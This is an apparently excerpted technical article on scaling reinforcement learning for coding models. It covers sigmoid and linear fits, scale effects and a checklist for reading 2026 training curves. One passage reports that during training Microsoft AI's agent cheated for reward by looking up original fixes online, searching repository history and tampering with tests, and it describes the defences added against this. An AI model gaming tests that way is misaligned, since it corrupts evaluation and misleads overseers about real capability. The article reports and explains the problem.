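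The compute axis counts the GPU-hours of the whole joint run, so the 12,600 GPU-hours the model needed to make 90% of its code gain include time spent on mathematics. Those hours cannot be divided neatly between the subjects, because practice in one may help with the other. Cheng and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on mathematics alone, and its LiveCodeBench score rose from 29.4% to 35.3%. When they added 5,000 coding problems to the training set, the score reached 36.7%, so most of the improvement came from mathematics alone. The coding problems mattered more on CodeContests, another set of programming problems, where the score rose from 21.0% to 23.6% with mathematics alone and to 30.2% with both.

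A run on code alone would show how much of the difference comes from the subject. The ScaleRL study doesn't include one.

### How firm the code ceiling is

Khatri and colleagues say that changing the range of points made little difference to the fits in any of their later runs, including the joint one, but they give detailed figures only for the 100,000-hour mathematics run. Their mathematics validation set has 1,000 problems, and they do not give the size of the one for code. They also did not repeat the joint run. Applying the two-point margin to the code ceiling of 0.615 therefore means using a margin taken from mathematics.

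Coding data can leave the fitted ceiling poorly determined. In an independent test, Cheng and colleagues fitted the same formula to the LiveCodeBench scores from their run on mathematics and code. The ceiling was 48.5% when they measured compute in GPU-hours and 38.0% when they measured it in training steps. The model had already scored 36.7%, so the predicted room for improvement was about 12 percentage points in the first fit and just over one in the second.

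Both fits used the same model and the same scores, and differed only in the unit of compute. If GPU-hours grow as a fixed power of the number of steps, switching between them changes B and C_mid but not A, the ceiling. Cheng and colleagues found that their runs came close to that relationship, but small departures from it, together with noise in the scores, were enough to move the ceiling by more than ten points. For their mathematics-only run, the fitted ceiling on LiveCodeBench reached 1.0, the highest value they allowed.

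Their conditions were harder than those in the ScaleRL study because they fitted only 200 training steps and used a downstream benchmark, whereas the ScaleRL code curve comes from a validation set that resembles the training problems. The 0.615 value is probably more reliable than 0.485 or 0.380. But the low exponent reduces its reliability, because when a curve approaches its ceiling slowly, more of the rise has to be extrapolated.

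More checks on the fit can help only up to a point. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) uses the same formula for RL on theorem proving and tests the fit by removing up to 30% of the latest data and dropping half of the points at random. The fitted ceiling varied by only 1.1%. The paper still treats the fit as an addition to long training runs rather than a substitute, since nobody can observe the true ceiling.

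### From the validation set to other coding work

Khatri and colleagues also tested the joint run on LiveCodeBench problems released between January and June 2025 and plotted the score against compute. They report that the benefits of scaling carried over to downstream tests. However, their table of fitted values covers only the validation sets, so it gives no ceiling or exponent for LiveCodeBench to compare with those of the code curve.

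LiveCodeBench is also close to the training material, as the DeepCoder set contains 600 of its problems. These are probably older than the ones in the test, since Luo and colleagues evaluated their own model on problems from August 2024 onwards. Their 14-billion-parameter model improved from 53.0% to 60.6% on LiveCodeBench after two and a half weeks of training on 32 Nvidia H100 chips, or about 13,400 GPU-hours. Its answers could be longer in the final test than in training, so the improvement isn't due to RL compute alone.

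Even on mathematics, Khatri and colleagues saw downstream scores stagnate early in runs with smaller batches while the validation score was still improving. A code validation score could likewise keep rising after the useful gains had stopped, and a smooth curve would not show that they had.

A limited supply of problems may also have lowered the ceiling. Adding RL compute meant going through the same problems again. At one pass per 1,500 GPU-hours, a 16,000 GPU-hour mathematics run makes about ten passes, and the recipe stops reusing problems that the model already solves at least 90% of the time. A company with a steady supply of new and harder coding problems could well reach a higher ceiling. In Interconnects' *How to scale RL* (2025), Nathan Lambert, who works on open language models at the research institute Ai2, says it is essential to reproduce the curves on other data. His team finds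 that 8-billion-parameter models can already solve most problems like those in Polaris after imitating worked reasoning, without any RL.

Lambert also points out that these fits serve a different purpose from pre-training scaling laws. Companies use pre-training laws to plan the model size and data for a large run. Researchers use an RL fit, which starts from a particular model, to decide which recipe to run for longer. An error in the estimated ceiling matters less for that decision if it affects every recipe in the same way, but it would still mislead someone trying to predict how good a coding model can become.

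The sigmoid also applies only to recipes that stay stable, because the curve can only rise and real runs sometimes get worse. The baseline recipe in the study became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of its answers exceeded the length limit.

All the coding problems in the joint run asked for a solution in a single response, so the model didn't explore a codebase, run commands or revise its work after seeing an error. Each of those steps adds turns to a rollout, and Khatri and colleagues leave multi-turn RL and work with agents to future studies.

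## Telling a straight line from a bend

The code curve in the ScaleRL study flattens towards a ceiling, while OpenAI's charts for o1 and o3 show a steadier climb. This difference could come from how the results are plotted rather than how the models learn, because the vertical scale can make steady improvement appear to bend, and a chart that covers too little compute can make a bending curve look straight. Anyone judging a new curve has to rule out both effects before calling it straight or bent.

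### Bends that the scale creates

Pass rates must flatten as they near 100%, even if the model keeps improving. Converting the pass rate R to odds, R / (1 − R), removes the upper limit. A pass rate of 50% gives odds of 1, 90% gives 9 and 99% gives 99.

In the simplest case of the sigmoid formula, the model starts at zero (R0 = 0) and its ceiling is 100% (A = 1). The pass rate then equals the share of the total gain, and the formula becomes

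R / (1 − R) = (C / C_mid)^B

Elo ratings use the same conversion. If a model solves a share R of problems rated d, its rating is

rating = d + 400 × log₁₀(R / (1 − R)) = d + 400 × B × log₁₀(C / C_mid)

The rating therefore rises by 400 × B points with every tenfold increase in compute and never slows down. Here are two invented models, both with B = 1 and a midpoint of 100 units:

| RL compute (units) | Pass rate, ceiling 100% | Rating points gained | Pass rate, ceiling 70% | Rating points gained |
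|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | – | 6% | – |
| 100 | 50% | 400 | 35% | 360 |
| 1,000 | 91% | 400 | 64% | 205 |
| 10,000 | 99% | 400 | 69% | 44 |

Both models' pass rates flatten as compute grows. For the model with the 100% ceiling, the last tenfold increase in compute adds only 8 points, but it cuts the failure rate from 9% to 1%, and the same progress would produce a large gain on harder problems. The other model's progress really does slow, because its pass rate can never exceed 70%.

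If the ceiling is 100%, a starting score above zero makes the rating climb slowly at first and then at a rate approaching 400 × B points per tenfold increase in compute, so it doesn't create a false slowdown. In this formula, the rating curve flattens at the top only if the ceiling is below 100%. The ScaleRL code curve shows diminishing returns by this test, because its ceiling of 61.5% limits the odds to about 1.6 however much compute the run uses.

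The ceiling may still come from faulty tests rather than the model's limits. Suppose some tasks have tests that reject every correct solution, so that the best possible score is M. A model that scores R overall then has odds of success on the remaining tasks of R / (M − R). Consider a hypothetical model that scores 60%, 72% and 80% at successive tenfold increases in compute. If every task is sound, the rating based on these odds rises by 94 points and then by 77. If 10% of the tasks are impossible, it rises by 120 points both times. If 16% are impossible, roughly the share that OpenAI's audit implied for SWE-bench Verified, it rises by 152 points and then by 209. The same three scores can therefore show slowing, steady or accelerating progress, depending on how many tasks are faulty.

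A mixture of easy and hard problems can also cause a temporary bend. If half the problems have a midpoint of 10 units and the other half 10,000, again with B = 1, the average pass rate goes from 25% at 10 units to 46%, 54% and 75% at successive tenfold increases. In rating points, the gains are 162, 56 and 162. Someone who saw only the first three scores would conclude that returns had collapsed, when in fact the model had solved almost all the easy problems and few of the hard ones. Separate curves for easy and hard problems would show this.

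Other vertical scales can mislead by changing which improvements look larger. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) plots the negative logarithm of the success rate, which it treats as the counterpart of pre-training loss. On that scale, going from 50% to 60% is nearly twice as large an improvement as going from 90% to 99%. On a rating scale, it is about a sixth as large (70 points against 417). A straight line on one scale is generally a curve on the other, so it helps to convert published scores back to pass rates before comparing them with others.

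Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, found a slowdown that no score limit can explain, although they studied test-time compute rather than RL. They gave four agents up to 100 million tokens per session on 14 open-ended tasks, such as making a program run faster, and compared the best solutions at different token budgets. They used ratings instead of raw scores because equal gains in raw score can represent very unequal progress. One more point at 80% may take much more work than ten more at 50%.

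Their reference point is a system that makes independent attempts and keeps the best. If one group has n attempts and another has m, the best attempt overall falls in the first group with probability n / (n + m). The odds are n to m, so each tenfold increase in attempts adds 400 rating points. Several agents gained faster than this at small budgets, but in the combined results all four were gaining more slowly than this by the largest budgets. A rating has no ceiling, so the slowdown means the agents were getting less from each further multiple of compute.

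### When a line and a sigmoid look the same

The opposite mistake is to treat a straight stretch as evidence that there is no ceiling. On a logarithmic compute axis, a sigmoid is steepest at its midpoint and almost straight on either side. A line that touches it there has the equation

share of total gain = 0.5 + (B / 4) × ln(C / C_mid)

When the sigmoid reaches 75% of the total gain, this line gives 77.5%, so the two never differ by more than 2.5% of the total gain between 25% and 75%. If RL raises a model's pass rate by 40 points in total, the difference over that range is at most one point.

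Between 25% and 75% of the gain, s / (1 − s) rises ninefold, from 1/3 to 3, so by the odds formula, compute must grow by a factor of 9^(1/B). This factor is about 7.5 for the ScaleRL code exponent of 1.09 and about 2.9 for the mathematics exponent of 2.05.

In practice the two shapes are even harder to separate, because a researcher would fit the line to the data rather than fix it at the midpoint. The last column shows the largest remaining gap after choosing the line that keeps that gap as small as possible:

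| Part of the gain covered | Compute range, B = 1.09 | Compute range, B = 2.05 | Largest gap, as share of total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% to 75% | 7.5-fold | 2.9-fold | 0.6% |
| 10% to 90% | 56-fold | 8.5-fold | 3.4% |
| 5% to 95% | 222-fold | 18-fold | 6.1% |

For a 40-point total gain, the gaps are about 0.2, 1.4 and 2.4 points. A code curve like ScaleRL's would have to cover more than a 50-fold range of compute before the bend clearly stood out from about one point of noise.

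The position of the data matters as well as the range. At B = 1.09, a stretch from 50% to 90% of the gain also covers a 7.5-fold range, but its largest gap from a straight line is 2.5%, about four times the gap for a stretch centred on the midpoint. Extra measurements late in a run are therefore more useful for telling a bend from a line than the same number near the middle.

The ceiling is also hard to estimate from a straight stretch. At the midpoint, the sigmoid rises by about 0.58 × B × (A − R0) per tenfold increase in compute, where A − R0 is the total gain. A slope of 20 points per tenfold increase could come from a total gain of 35 points with B = 1 or 17 points with B = 2. The slope gives only the product of B and the total gain, and even that assumes the data lie near the midpoint, which a straight stretch does not show.

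*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* fits a line to results from RL on chess models of four sizes, because the data determined a sigmoid well enough for only one of them, the 20-million-parameter model. The line is a first-order Taylor expansion of the sigmoid, which is the tangent to the curve at one point. On easy puzzles, stronger models were already close to saturation, and their fitted slopes were smaller. The paper therefore warns that the line is a local approximation and not evidence of unlimited improvement.

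A straight line can be ruled out if the data cover a wide enough range. *EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark from ByteDance's Seed team, tracks agents as they work on 134 long tasks. It measures working time rather than RL compute, but the problem of choosing a curve is the same. The team used runs of 12, 28 and 72 hours to compare a line with four S-shaped curves. The line had a typical error of 0.717 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 0.390 to 0.404 for the S-shaped curves.

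The result is good evidence for a bend, even allowing for the extra adjustable number in each S-shaped formula, but much weaker evidence for any particular S-shape. The choice of shape affects the estimated ceiling because the formulas approach it at different speeds. The remaining gap shrinks as a power of time in the sigmoid, but exponentially in the Weibull curve, another of the four. Two curves can therefore fit the same data almost equally well and still imply different final scores.

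### A test at nearly twice the compute

Cheng and colleagues tested both shapes on later scores left out of the fit. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base twice, once on 48,000 mathematics problems and once on the same problems plus the 5,000 coding problems. Each step covered 512 problems with 16 attempts at each, or 8,192 rollouts of up to 16,384 tokens each. A mathematics rollout earned a reward for a correct final answer, while a coding rollout earned the fraction of ten tests that its program passed.

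They fitted a sigmoid and a line to the scores up to step 200, measuring compute in GPU-hours. They then continued both runs to step 350, which was 1.75 times as many steps but nearly twice as many GPU-hours, because the answers had grown longer. The five benchmarks were MATH500, two years of the AIME exam, LiveCodeBench and ACPBench, a test of reasoning about plans.

Up to step 200, the curves were often almost indistinguishable. The paper gives an average R² above 0.99 for both. R² is the share of the variation in the scores that a curve accounts for, with 1 being a perfect fit. That average probably refers to the combined score across the five benchmarks, since the fits to single benchmarks were looser:

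| Benchmark | Mathematics run, sigmoid | Mathematics run, line | Mixed run, sigmoid | Mixed run, line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 0.982 | 0.975 | 0.965 | 0.948 |
| AIME 2024 | 0.981 | 0.982 | 0.987 | 0.981 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.942 | 0.920 | 0.962 | 0.973 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.881 | 0.845 | 0.873 | 0.857 |
| ACPBench | 0.861 | 0.851 | 0.926 | 0.934 |

As training continued, the mathematics run followed the line more closely, while the mixed run flattened. The line increasingly overestimated the mixed run's later scores on MATH500, AIME and ACPBench, as well as its average score, and the sigmoid forecast them better.

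The R² values would not have helped anyone choose between the line and the sigmoid at step 200. In the mathematics run, the sigmoid had the higher R² on four of the five benchmarks, but the line gave the better forecast overall. On ACPBench in the mixed run, the line had the higher R², but the sigmoid gave the better forecast of later scores.

A fitted ceiling could also have misled a reader into thinking that the mathematics run had little left to gain. On AIME 2024, the sigmoid for that run had a ceiling of 36.1%, only three points above the score at step 200.

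It is unclear why the mixed run flattened first. It had climbed faster, gaining about 22 points on AIME 2024 per tenfold increase in compute, compared with 13 for the mathematics run, so it may have been closer to its ceiling. There was only one run of each kind, so the difference could also be due to chance.

Forecasts for coding and planning were less reliable than those for mathematics, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to noisy training. On LiveCodeBench, there was also little improvement to predict. The fitted lines rise by about 3 points per tenfold increase in compute in the mathematics run and 4.5 in the mixed run, so doubling the compute should add only 0.9 and 1.3 points, respectively.

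The LiveCodeBench sigmoids predict gains of nearly 2 points in both runs, more than the lines predict. A sigmoid gets steeper as compute grows until it reaches its midpoint, and the fitted midpoints lie well beyond the compute used in the fit, at 8,930 GPU-hours for the mixed run and more than a million for the mathematics run. Choosing a sigmoid therefore doesn't by itself show that returns are diminishing.

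### Why one process can produce both shapes

Cheng and colleagues also worked out why both formulas fit so well. In each rollout of their mathematical model of RL, the language model first picks a strategy from a fixed list, such as sorting the input or checking every pair, and then carries it out. Only some strategies are valid for a given problem.

To derive the curves, they simplify further. There is only one training problem. From some point onwards, the model's skill at carrying out a valid strategy stops changing, and all valid strategies are equally likely, as are all invalid ones. Training time stands in for compute. Under these assumptions, only p matters, the probability of picking a valid strategy, and it changes at the rate

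dp/dt ≈ k × [p × (1 − p)]²

where k is a constant. One factor of p × (1 − p) comes from the learning signal, which is weak when nearly all attempts are valid or nearly all are invalid. The other comes from converting changes in the model's internal scores into changes in probability, which is also slow near 0 and 1. Learning is therefore slow, then fast, then slow again.

They extend the analysis from the training problem to a benchmark by assuming that training changes which strategy the model chooses on each test problem, but not how well it carries that strategy out. The log-odds of choosing one of the strategies that worked in training change in proportion to the change on the training problem, by an amount that also depends on how similar the model's internal representations of the two problems are. The benchmark score is the average over all its problems.

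Cheng and colleagues prove that each formula comes close to solving these equations over a limited range of compute, though neither solves them exactly. If p rises from a to b, the error bound is roughly proportional to (b − a)², so halving the rise in p cuts the bound to about a quarter. A line and a sigmoid can both fit a short run because both approximate the same process.

The guarantees are modest over wider ranges. The main text gives maximum errors below 1% for ranges of up to 30 percentage points, but the appendix plots bounds of a few percentage points. When p rises from 65% to 95%, for example, the bound is 4.90% for the sigmoid and 1.75% for the line. These are worst cases rather than expected errors, but they don't support a general preference for the sigmoid.

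The theory also gives no reason to treat a fitted ceiling as the limit of learning. In the idealised model, p eventually approaches 100% on the training problem, whatever the ceiling of a sigmoid fitted to part of the run. Cheng and colleagues say that longer forecasts need separate tests.

The assumptions are far from a real coding run, which uses thousands of problems and improves the model's ability to carry out solutions as well as its choice of strategy. The derivation also assumes that training helps on every test problem, but in the paper's experiments, scores on a tool-use benchmark fell from 30.9% to 22.7% after mathematics training and to 20.6% after mixed training. The theory plausibly explains why the formulas resemble real curves, but we can't use it to predict which formula a particular run will follow.

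### A checklist for a published curve

These checks apply to any RL curve, including those that companies published for coding models in 2026.

1. Convert the pass rates to odds, after allowing for tasks that no model could pass. If the bend disappears, the scale created it. If it remains, look for separate results on easy and hard problems.

2. Divide the highest compute on the chart by the lowest. With an exponent near 1, a range of less than about tenfold around the midpoint can't distinguish a line from a sigmoid. If the chart has no numbers on its compute axis, this check is impossible unless the publisher gives the relative spacing of the points.

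3. Find out what the compute axis measures. In the mixed run of Cheng and colleagues, the same progress on LiveCodeBench comes to 4.5 points per tenfold in GPU-hours but 6.1 per tenfold in training steps. The starting point matters too. Suppose a model gains 10 points per tenfold of total RL compute and has already used 1,000 units when the chart starts again from zero. Between 10 and 10,000 additional units, its successive gains per tenfold would be 0.4, 2.6 and 7.4 points, which looks like acceleration.

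4. Check that the data and recipe stayed the same. He and colleagues compared two runs of an 8-billion-parameter model with identical totals of generated tokens and training FLOP. The runs differed in how they divided the data among tasks, environments and repeated attempts, and their success rates differed by 14 points. Most of those tests were not coding tests, but the example shows that a point's position on the compute axis doesn't determine its score. If the data mix changes along a curve, part of its slope comes from the data.

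5. See whether the scores come from training problems, held-out problems or a separate benchmark. Training scores can rise because the model has memorised answers. They can also flatten while the model is still improving, if the recipe keeps replacing solved problems with harder ones. Held-out problems avoid the first difficulty and, if the set is fixed, the second. Only a separate benchmark shows whether the skill carries over to other work.

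6. Ask for the unsmoothed scores. A moving average mixes new results with older ones, so it delays the appearance of a bend and hides temporary drops. Averaging many tasks has a related effect. In *EdgeBench*, the error of the sigmoid fit fell steadily as the team averaged more tasks, while the curves for single tasks included long plateaus and sudden jumps. A smooth average can be a fair summary, but a high R² on it says little about any one task.

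7. Find out how the publisher chose the checkpoints. If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten equally good checkpoints will be about 1.5 points above their average. With 50 checkpoints, the expected excess is about 2.2 points. A chart of the best score so far can therefore keep creeping upwards after the model has stopped improving. It also can't show a decline. Choosing the checkpoint on one set of problems and reporting its score on another avoids the bias.

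8. Look for a forecast that the researchers made before they extended the run, with the predictions of a line alongside those of a sigmoid. The extension has to be long enough to separate them. If the fit covers the range from 25% to 75% of the gain and B is 1.09, doubling the compute opens a gap of about 7% of the total gain. For a model that gains 30 points in all, that is 2 points, which a careful evaluation could detect. With B at 2.05, the gap would be nearly 5 points. If the fit ends near the midpoint, doubling the compute barely separates the two shapes, and an accurate forecast would support both.

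## Curves from competitive programming and software engineering in 2026

In 2026, several AI companies published RL curves for their coding models, and other teams released smaller runs with detailed scores. Most of the models are far larger than the 8-billion-parameter one in the ScaleRL study, and many work as agents in real codebases. The curves are harder to interpret because most measure compute in training steps, and engineers often changed the recipe, data or even the underlying model partway through.

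Four publications supply most of the evidence. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* is the technical report on a reasoning model that the company released in June. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) is a launch post from April. Cursor published its *Composer 2 Technical Report* in March. In *LEGO-RL*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe three open runs by researchers at Huawei and the Chinese University of Hong Kong.

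| Run | Tasks behind the curve | Compute axis | Shape reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Thinking-1, STEM climb | Hard part of LiveCodeBench v6 | Thousands of steps | Log-linear |
| MAI-Thinking-1, agentic climb | SWE-bench Verified | Thousands of steps | Log-linear |
| Muse Spark | Training tasks and held-out tasks | Steps | Log-linear on training tasks, smooth on held-out ones |
| Composer 2 | Held-out coding tasks and CursorBench | Progress through the RL run | Steady rise |
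| LEGO-RL, three runs | SWE-bench Verified | 126 steps | None claimed |

### MAI-Thinking-1 on contest problems

MAI-Thinking-1 has about a trillion parameters, with 35 billion active per token. Microsoft AI pre-trained it on 30 trillion tokens and tried to exclude text written by other models, so RL began from a model that had never been trained on worked reasoning. Khatri and colleagues started from a model that had already been trained to imitate such reasoning. Part of the improvement over Microsoft's long RL run therefore reflects gains that other developers make before RL begins.

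Microsoft AI trained three specialist models with RL and later merged them. The longest run, which it calls the STEM climb, covered mathematics, science and contest programming. To track progress in coding, the company plotted the model's pass@1 during training on hard LiveCodeBench v6 problems from after January 2025. It describes its climbs as log-linear over "many thousands of steps", but doesn't report a slope or compare the line with a sigmoid.

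Code was a small part of the training material, which had 160,000 contest problems with tests and more than 5 million other STEM questions. The run may have drawn on the contest problems more often than their number suggests, but much of the compute plotted on the axis probably went into other subjects, as in ScaleRL's joint run.

The compute per step also varies. Each step trains on up to 12,000 rollouts, in groups of 128 per problem. To avoid wasting compute, Microsoft AI first samples 16 attempts at each problem and drops the problem unless between 5% and 80% of them pass. It then keeps the full group only if the pass rate is between 10% and 80%. This filter removes problems the model has already mastered, but the step count doesn't include attempts at the rejected problems.

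Longer answers probably make a bigger difference. The run began with a limit of about 8,000 tokens per rollout, which Microsoft AI doubled four times to reach 128,000. If compute per step grew smoothly by the same factor of 16 while the number of steps grew a hundredfold, total compute would grow 1,600-fold, or 3.2 tenfold increases rather than two. A model that gained 10 points per tenfold increase in steps would then gain only 6.2 per tenfold increase in compute, though the line would still be straight. The real correction is likely to be smaller, because the average answer length may have grown more slowly than the limit.

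### One climb or several

A more detailed chart of the STEM climb marks where Microsoft AI intervened. Early in the project, small numerical differences between the software that generated rollouts and the software that updated the model sometimes built up until the run collapsed. Returning to an earlier checkpoint often didn't help, because these differences had damaged the model's parameters many steps before the scores fell.

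The engineers instead used self-distillation. They collected about a million successful reasoning traces from the RL run, mostly from its later stages, and trained a copy of the pre-RL model to imitate them. They then resumed RL from that copy. After RL resumed, the model did better when the traces came from a range of strong checkpoints than when they all came from the final one, possibly because the traces were more varied.

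These restarts add little compute. At 12,000 rollouts per step, a million traces is 83 RL steps' worth. The traces already exist, so the model only has to train on them, which takes about six of the eight FLOP per parameter that an RL step uses on each token. One pass over the traces therefore takes about as much compute as 60 of the run's thousands of RL steps.

The larger problem is that Microsoft AI also used self-distillation to transfer what the model had learned to newer base models as they became available, so any improvement from better pre-training looks like a gain from RL on a chart of RL steps. During RL training, the company also raised the length limit, removed a penalty on long answers at the 128,000-token stage, slightly lowered the learning rate for longer rollouts, and fixed the instabilities that had caused the collapses.

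The STEM climb is therefore several curves joined together, and it can look nearly straight even if no single stretch is. Each stretch could be levelling off towards its own ceiling, as the ScaleRL runs did, until a better base model or a higher length limit raised that ceiling. Microsoft AI's main chart also averages the scores of three neighbouring checkpoints, which would smooth the joins.

The company presents the whole process as a "hill-climbing machine", and the chart is good evidence that the process works, because contest scores kept rising through thousands of steps and repeated repairs. But to measure the return on RL compute for a fixed model and recipe, we would need to fit each stretch of the curve between interventions separately and check whether the later ones flatten.

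The finished model scored 87.7% on LiveCodeBench v6, but that score can't be added to the end of this curve, because the curve covers only a hard subset of the benchmark and the finished model had further training. Microsoft AI merged the three specialists by imitation, then gave the merged model a final, lighter round of RL.

### Muse Spark and the share of code

Meta also measures RL compute in steps. It reports log-linear growth in pass@1 and pass@16 on the training data for Muse Spark, a multimodal model. Accuracy on a held-out set rose smoothly too, so the model wasn't just memorising its training problems.

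Meta does not say how much of either set is code. Its post lists coding workflows and long-running agent tasks among the areas where the model still falls short. The curve is therefore useful evidence that RL can scale smoothly on a mixture of tasks, but only weak evidence about coding.

Meta takes the rise in pass@16 as a sign that RL made the model more reliable without making its reasoning less diverse. That seems reasonable, but the rise doesn't show that the model learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before. If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, it has a 15% chance of solving it at least once in 16. Raising the success rate to 10% lifts that chance to 81%, so pass@16 can rise on problems the model could already solve occasionally. Testing with hundreds or thousands of attempts per problem would make it easier to tell new ability from better reliability.

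The compute used per step may even have fallen during part of the Muse Spark run. Meta penalised long thinking, and on some tests, including AIME, the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and later lengthened its answers again. If the same happened on the training tasks, equal numbers of steps at different points in the run used quite different amounts of compute.

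Meta said it had "significantly scaled up training compute on coding tasks" for Muse Spark 1.2, its August update (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*). DataNorth's *Meta releases Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Code* gives the model a score of 59.3% on DeepSWE v1.1, a benchmark of 113 tasks, against 53.0% for what is presumably Muse Spark 1.1. The difference is about seven tasks. Meta also widened the range of training environments and trained the model together with its new coding agent, so the extra compute may account for only part of the gain.

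### Open runs with coding agents

The three LEGO-RL runs give the most detailed public account of what happens when an agent trains on code. Du and colleagues used Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model with about 3 billion active parameters, and trained it separately with three scaffolds. Each run went through the same 2,699 tasks three times, with eight rollouts per task each time. The researchers tested checkpoints on SWE-bench Verified:

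| Scaffold | Score before RL | Peak score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands SDK | 64.0% | 70.4% | 6.4 points |
| Claude Code | 62.4% | 68.2% | 5.8 points |
| OpenCode | 57.2% | 66.6% | 9.4 points |

Each run totals about 65,000 rollouts. Applying the rule of thumb for FLOP to their average length gives roughly 10²⁰ FLOP per run, thousands of times less than the estimate for DeepSeek-R1's reasoning training. The gains are substantial for that amount of compute. Without this training, the next generation of the base model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, scored only 1.0 to 3.4 points higher than Qwen3.5 under the same scaffolds.

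The peak scores probably overstate the gains slightly, because the researchers chose the best checkpoint on the same benchmark they report. With one attempt at each of 500 tasks, chance could move a score by up to about two points either way. Because the total gains are small, this noise makes it impossible to tell whether the curves are straight or bending.

The gains may also depend on the scaffold. Du and colleagues tested KAT-Coder-V2.5-Dev, a coding model that another team had trained from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with imitation and RL. It beat its base model by 3.4 points under Claude Code but was 0.4 points worse under OpenHands. A curve measured with one scaffold could therefore overstate the gains for a developer using another.

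Choosing suitable tasks was essential. Du and colleagues kept only tasks that a separate model had solved in one to three of four attempts. When they trained on a random sample of unfiltered tasks instead, the model ended at about its starting score. The separate model had never solved 73% of those tasks and had always solved another 13%, so few could give the agent both passes and failures to learn from.

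Even the screened tasks became less useful as the model improved. In the OpenHands run, the share of groups that gave no training signal, because all eight rollouts passed or all eight failed, rose from 44.7% in the first pass through the tasks to 51.4% in the last. The average response also grew from 43,500 to 90,900 tokens. As a result, the run used about 2.4 times as many tokens at the end as at the start for each group that did give a training signal.

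*Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports on an earlier open project that started from a much weaker agent, a 72-billion-parameter model that scored 11% on SWE-bench Verified. The team raised the score to 39.0% by fine-tuning the model on successful attempts and then applying RL, so not all of the 28-point gain is a return on RL compute.

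### How agents change the compute axis

A model solves a contest problem by writing one long answer, whereas an agent alternates between writing and waiting as it runs commands, reads their output and decides what to do next. In the OpenHands run, the average rollout grew from 47 turns to 83 during training, while tokens per turn rose by only 17%. The agent learned to check its work more often. By the end, it reread a file after editing it in 98% of rollouts, up from 74%, and looked at about seven files before its first edit, up from three or four.

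This checking may be a large part of what the agent learned, but it raises training compute per step and test-time compute per task.

A count of GPU-hours includes time that GPUs spend idle, whereas a count of FLOP does not. The GPUs that update the model spent 41% of training time waiting for rollouts in the OpenHands run and 66% in the Claude Code run. An average OpenHands rollout took about 15 minutes, and the slowest 1% took more than 53 minutes. Du and colleagues found that 91% of rollout time went on the agent's own work, which includes generating text and running commands. Setting up the environment took 2% and the final tests took 4%.

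Companies try to reduce the waiting by dividing GPUs carefully between generation and training. Baronio, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update*, give a simple rule from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. Both halves of the system finish at the same time when

training GPUs / generating GPUs = (1 + r) × s_roll / s_train

Here r is the number of new input tokens, such as command outputs, for each token the model writes. s_roll is the number of tokens each generating GPU writes per second, and s_train is the number each training GPU processes per second. Generation is usually much slower, so it needs most of the hardware. Microsoft AI's largest RL job used 4,096 of its 4,864 chips to generate rollouts.

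A GPU compute axis leaves out some of the cost. For DeepSWE, an open coding agent unrelated to the benchmark of the same name, Together AI describes a cluster that could grow beyond 1,000 CPU cores just to run the environments. Cursor built a system for running hundreds of thousands of isolated coding environments, according to Rush in *A technical report on Composer 2*. Two agent runs that use the same number of FLOP could therefore have quite different costs.

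The single reward at the end is also a less precise signal for an agent, whose rollouts can involve hundreds of tool calls. If the agent makes a mistaken call and still passes, RL reinforces that call along with the rest.

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes one way to give the model more detailed feedback during training. When the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist, Cursor's software inserts a short hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools, which changes the model's token probabilities. Cursor then trains the model, without the hint, to move towards those probabilities for that turn. This corrects the specific mistake, but it also means that part of the improvement in such a run doesn't come from the final reward.

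Finally, an agent's score can fall for reasons unrelated to the model. In one of Du and colleagues' diagnostic runs, the validation reward dropped from 0.556 to 0.150 because faulty task set-up let only 60 of 172 rollouts reach the tests. In the main runs, they excluded between 2.4% and 7.1% of rollouts from training because of timeouts and failed environments. When an agent's curve dips suddenly, it is worth checking the failure rate before concluding that RL has reached a limit.

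### MAI-Thinking-1 on software tasks

Microsoft AI's agentic climb uses the same basic recipe as its STEM climb, but the model works in a codebase with one tool for running commands and one for editing text. The company plots pass@1 on SWE-bench Verified and again describes the climb as log-linear.

It built the training tasks from public code on GitHub. It started with 102 million pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project, and kept those that had tests and a linked issue. An AI agent then tried to build a working environment for each. After further checks, 265,617 tasks from 94,044 repositories remained. The model earns the reward for solving an issue only if it makes the relevant failing tests pass without breaking tests that already passed.

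The run also included mathematics, science and contest programming. Microsoft AI found that these problems stabilised training and improved performance on software tasks, but training on agentic tasks did not change the STEM scores. Some of the rise on SWE-bench Verified therefore comes from compute used on other kinds of problems, and a run on software tasks alone might have raised the score more slowly.

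Microsoft AI also had to stop the agent from earning rewards by cheating. It caught the agent looking up the original fix online, searching the repository's history for it, and tampering with the tests. In response, it restricted internet access, removed later changes from the history, and restored any test files the agent had edited. Without such defences, a training curve can keep rising even if the agent is only getting better at cheating.

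The finished model scored 73.5% on SWE-bench Verified. On SWE-Bench Pro it scored 52.8%, 0.6 points behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, it scored 46.0% against 65.4% for Opus. Microsoft AI did not train the model in environments designed for that kind of work. Even a long, steady rise in SWE-bench Verified scores wouldn't show how well the model handles other coding jobs.

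### SWE-bench Verified near its ceiling

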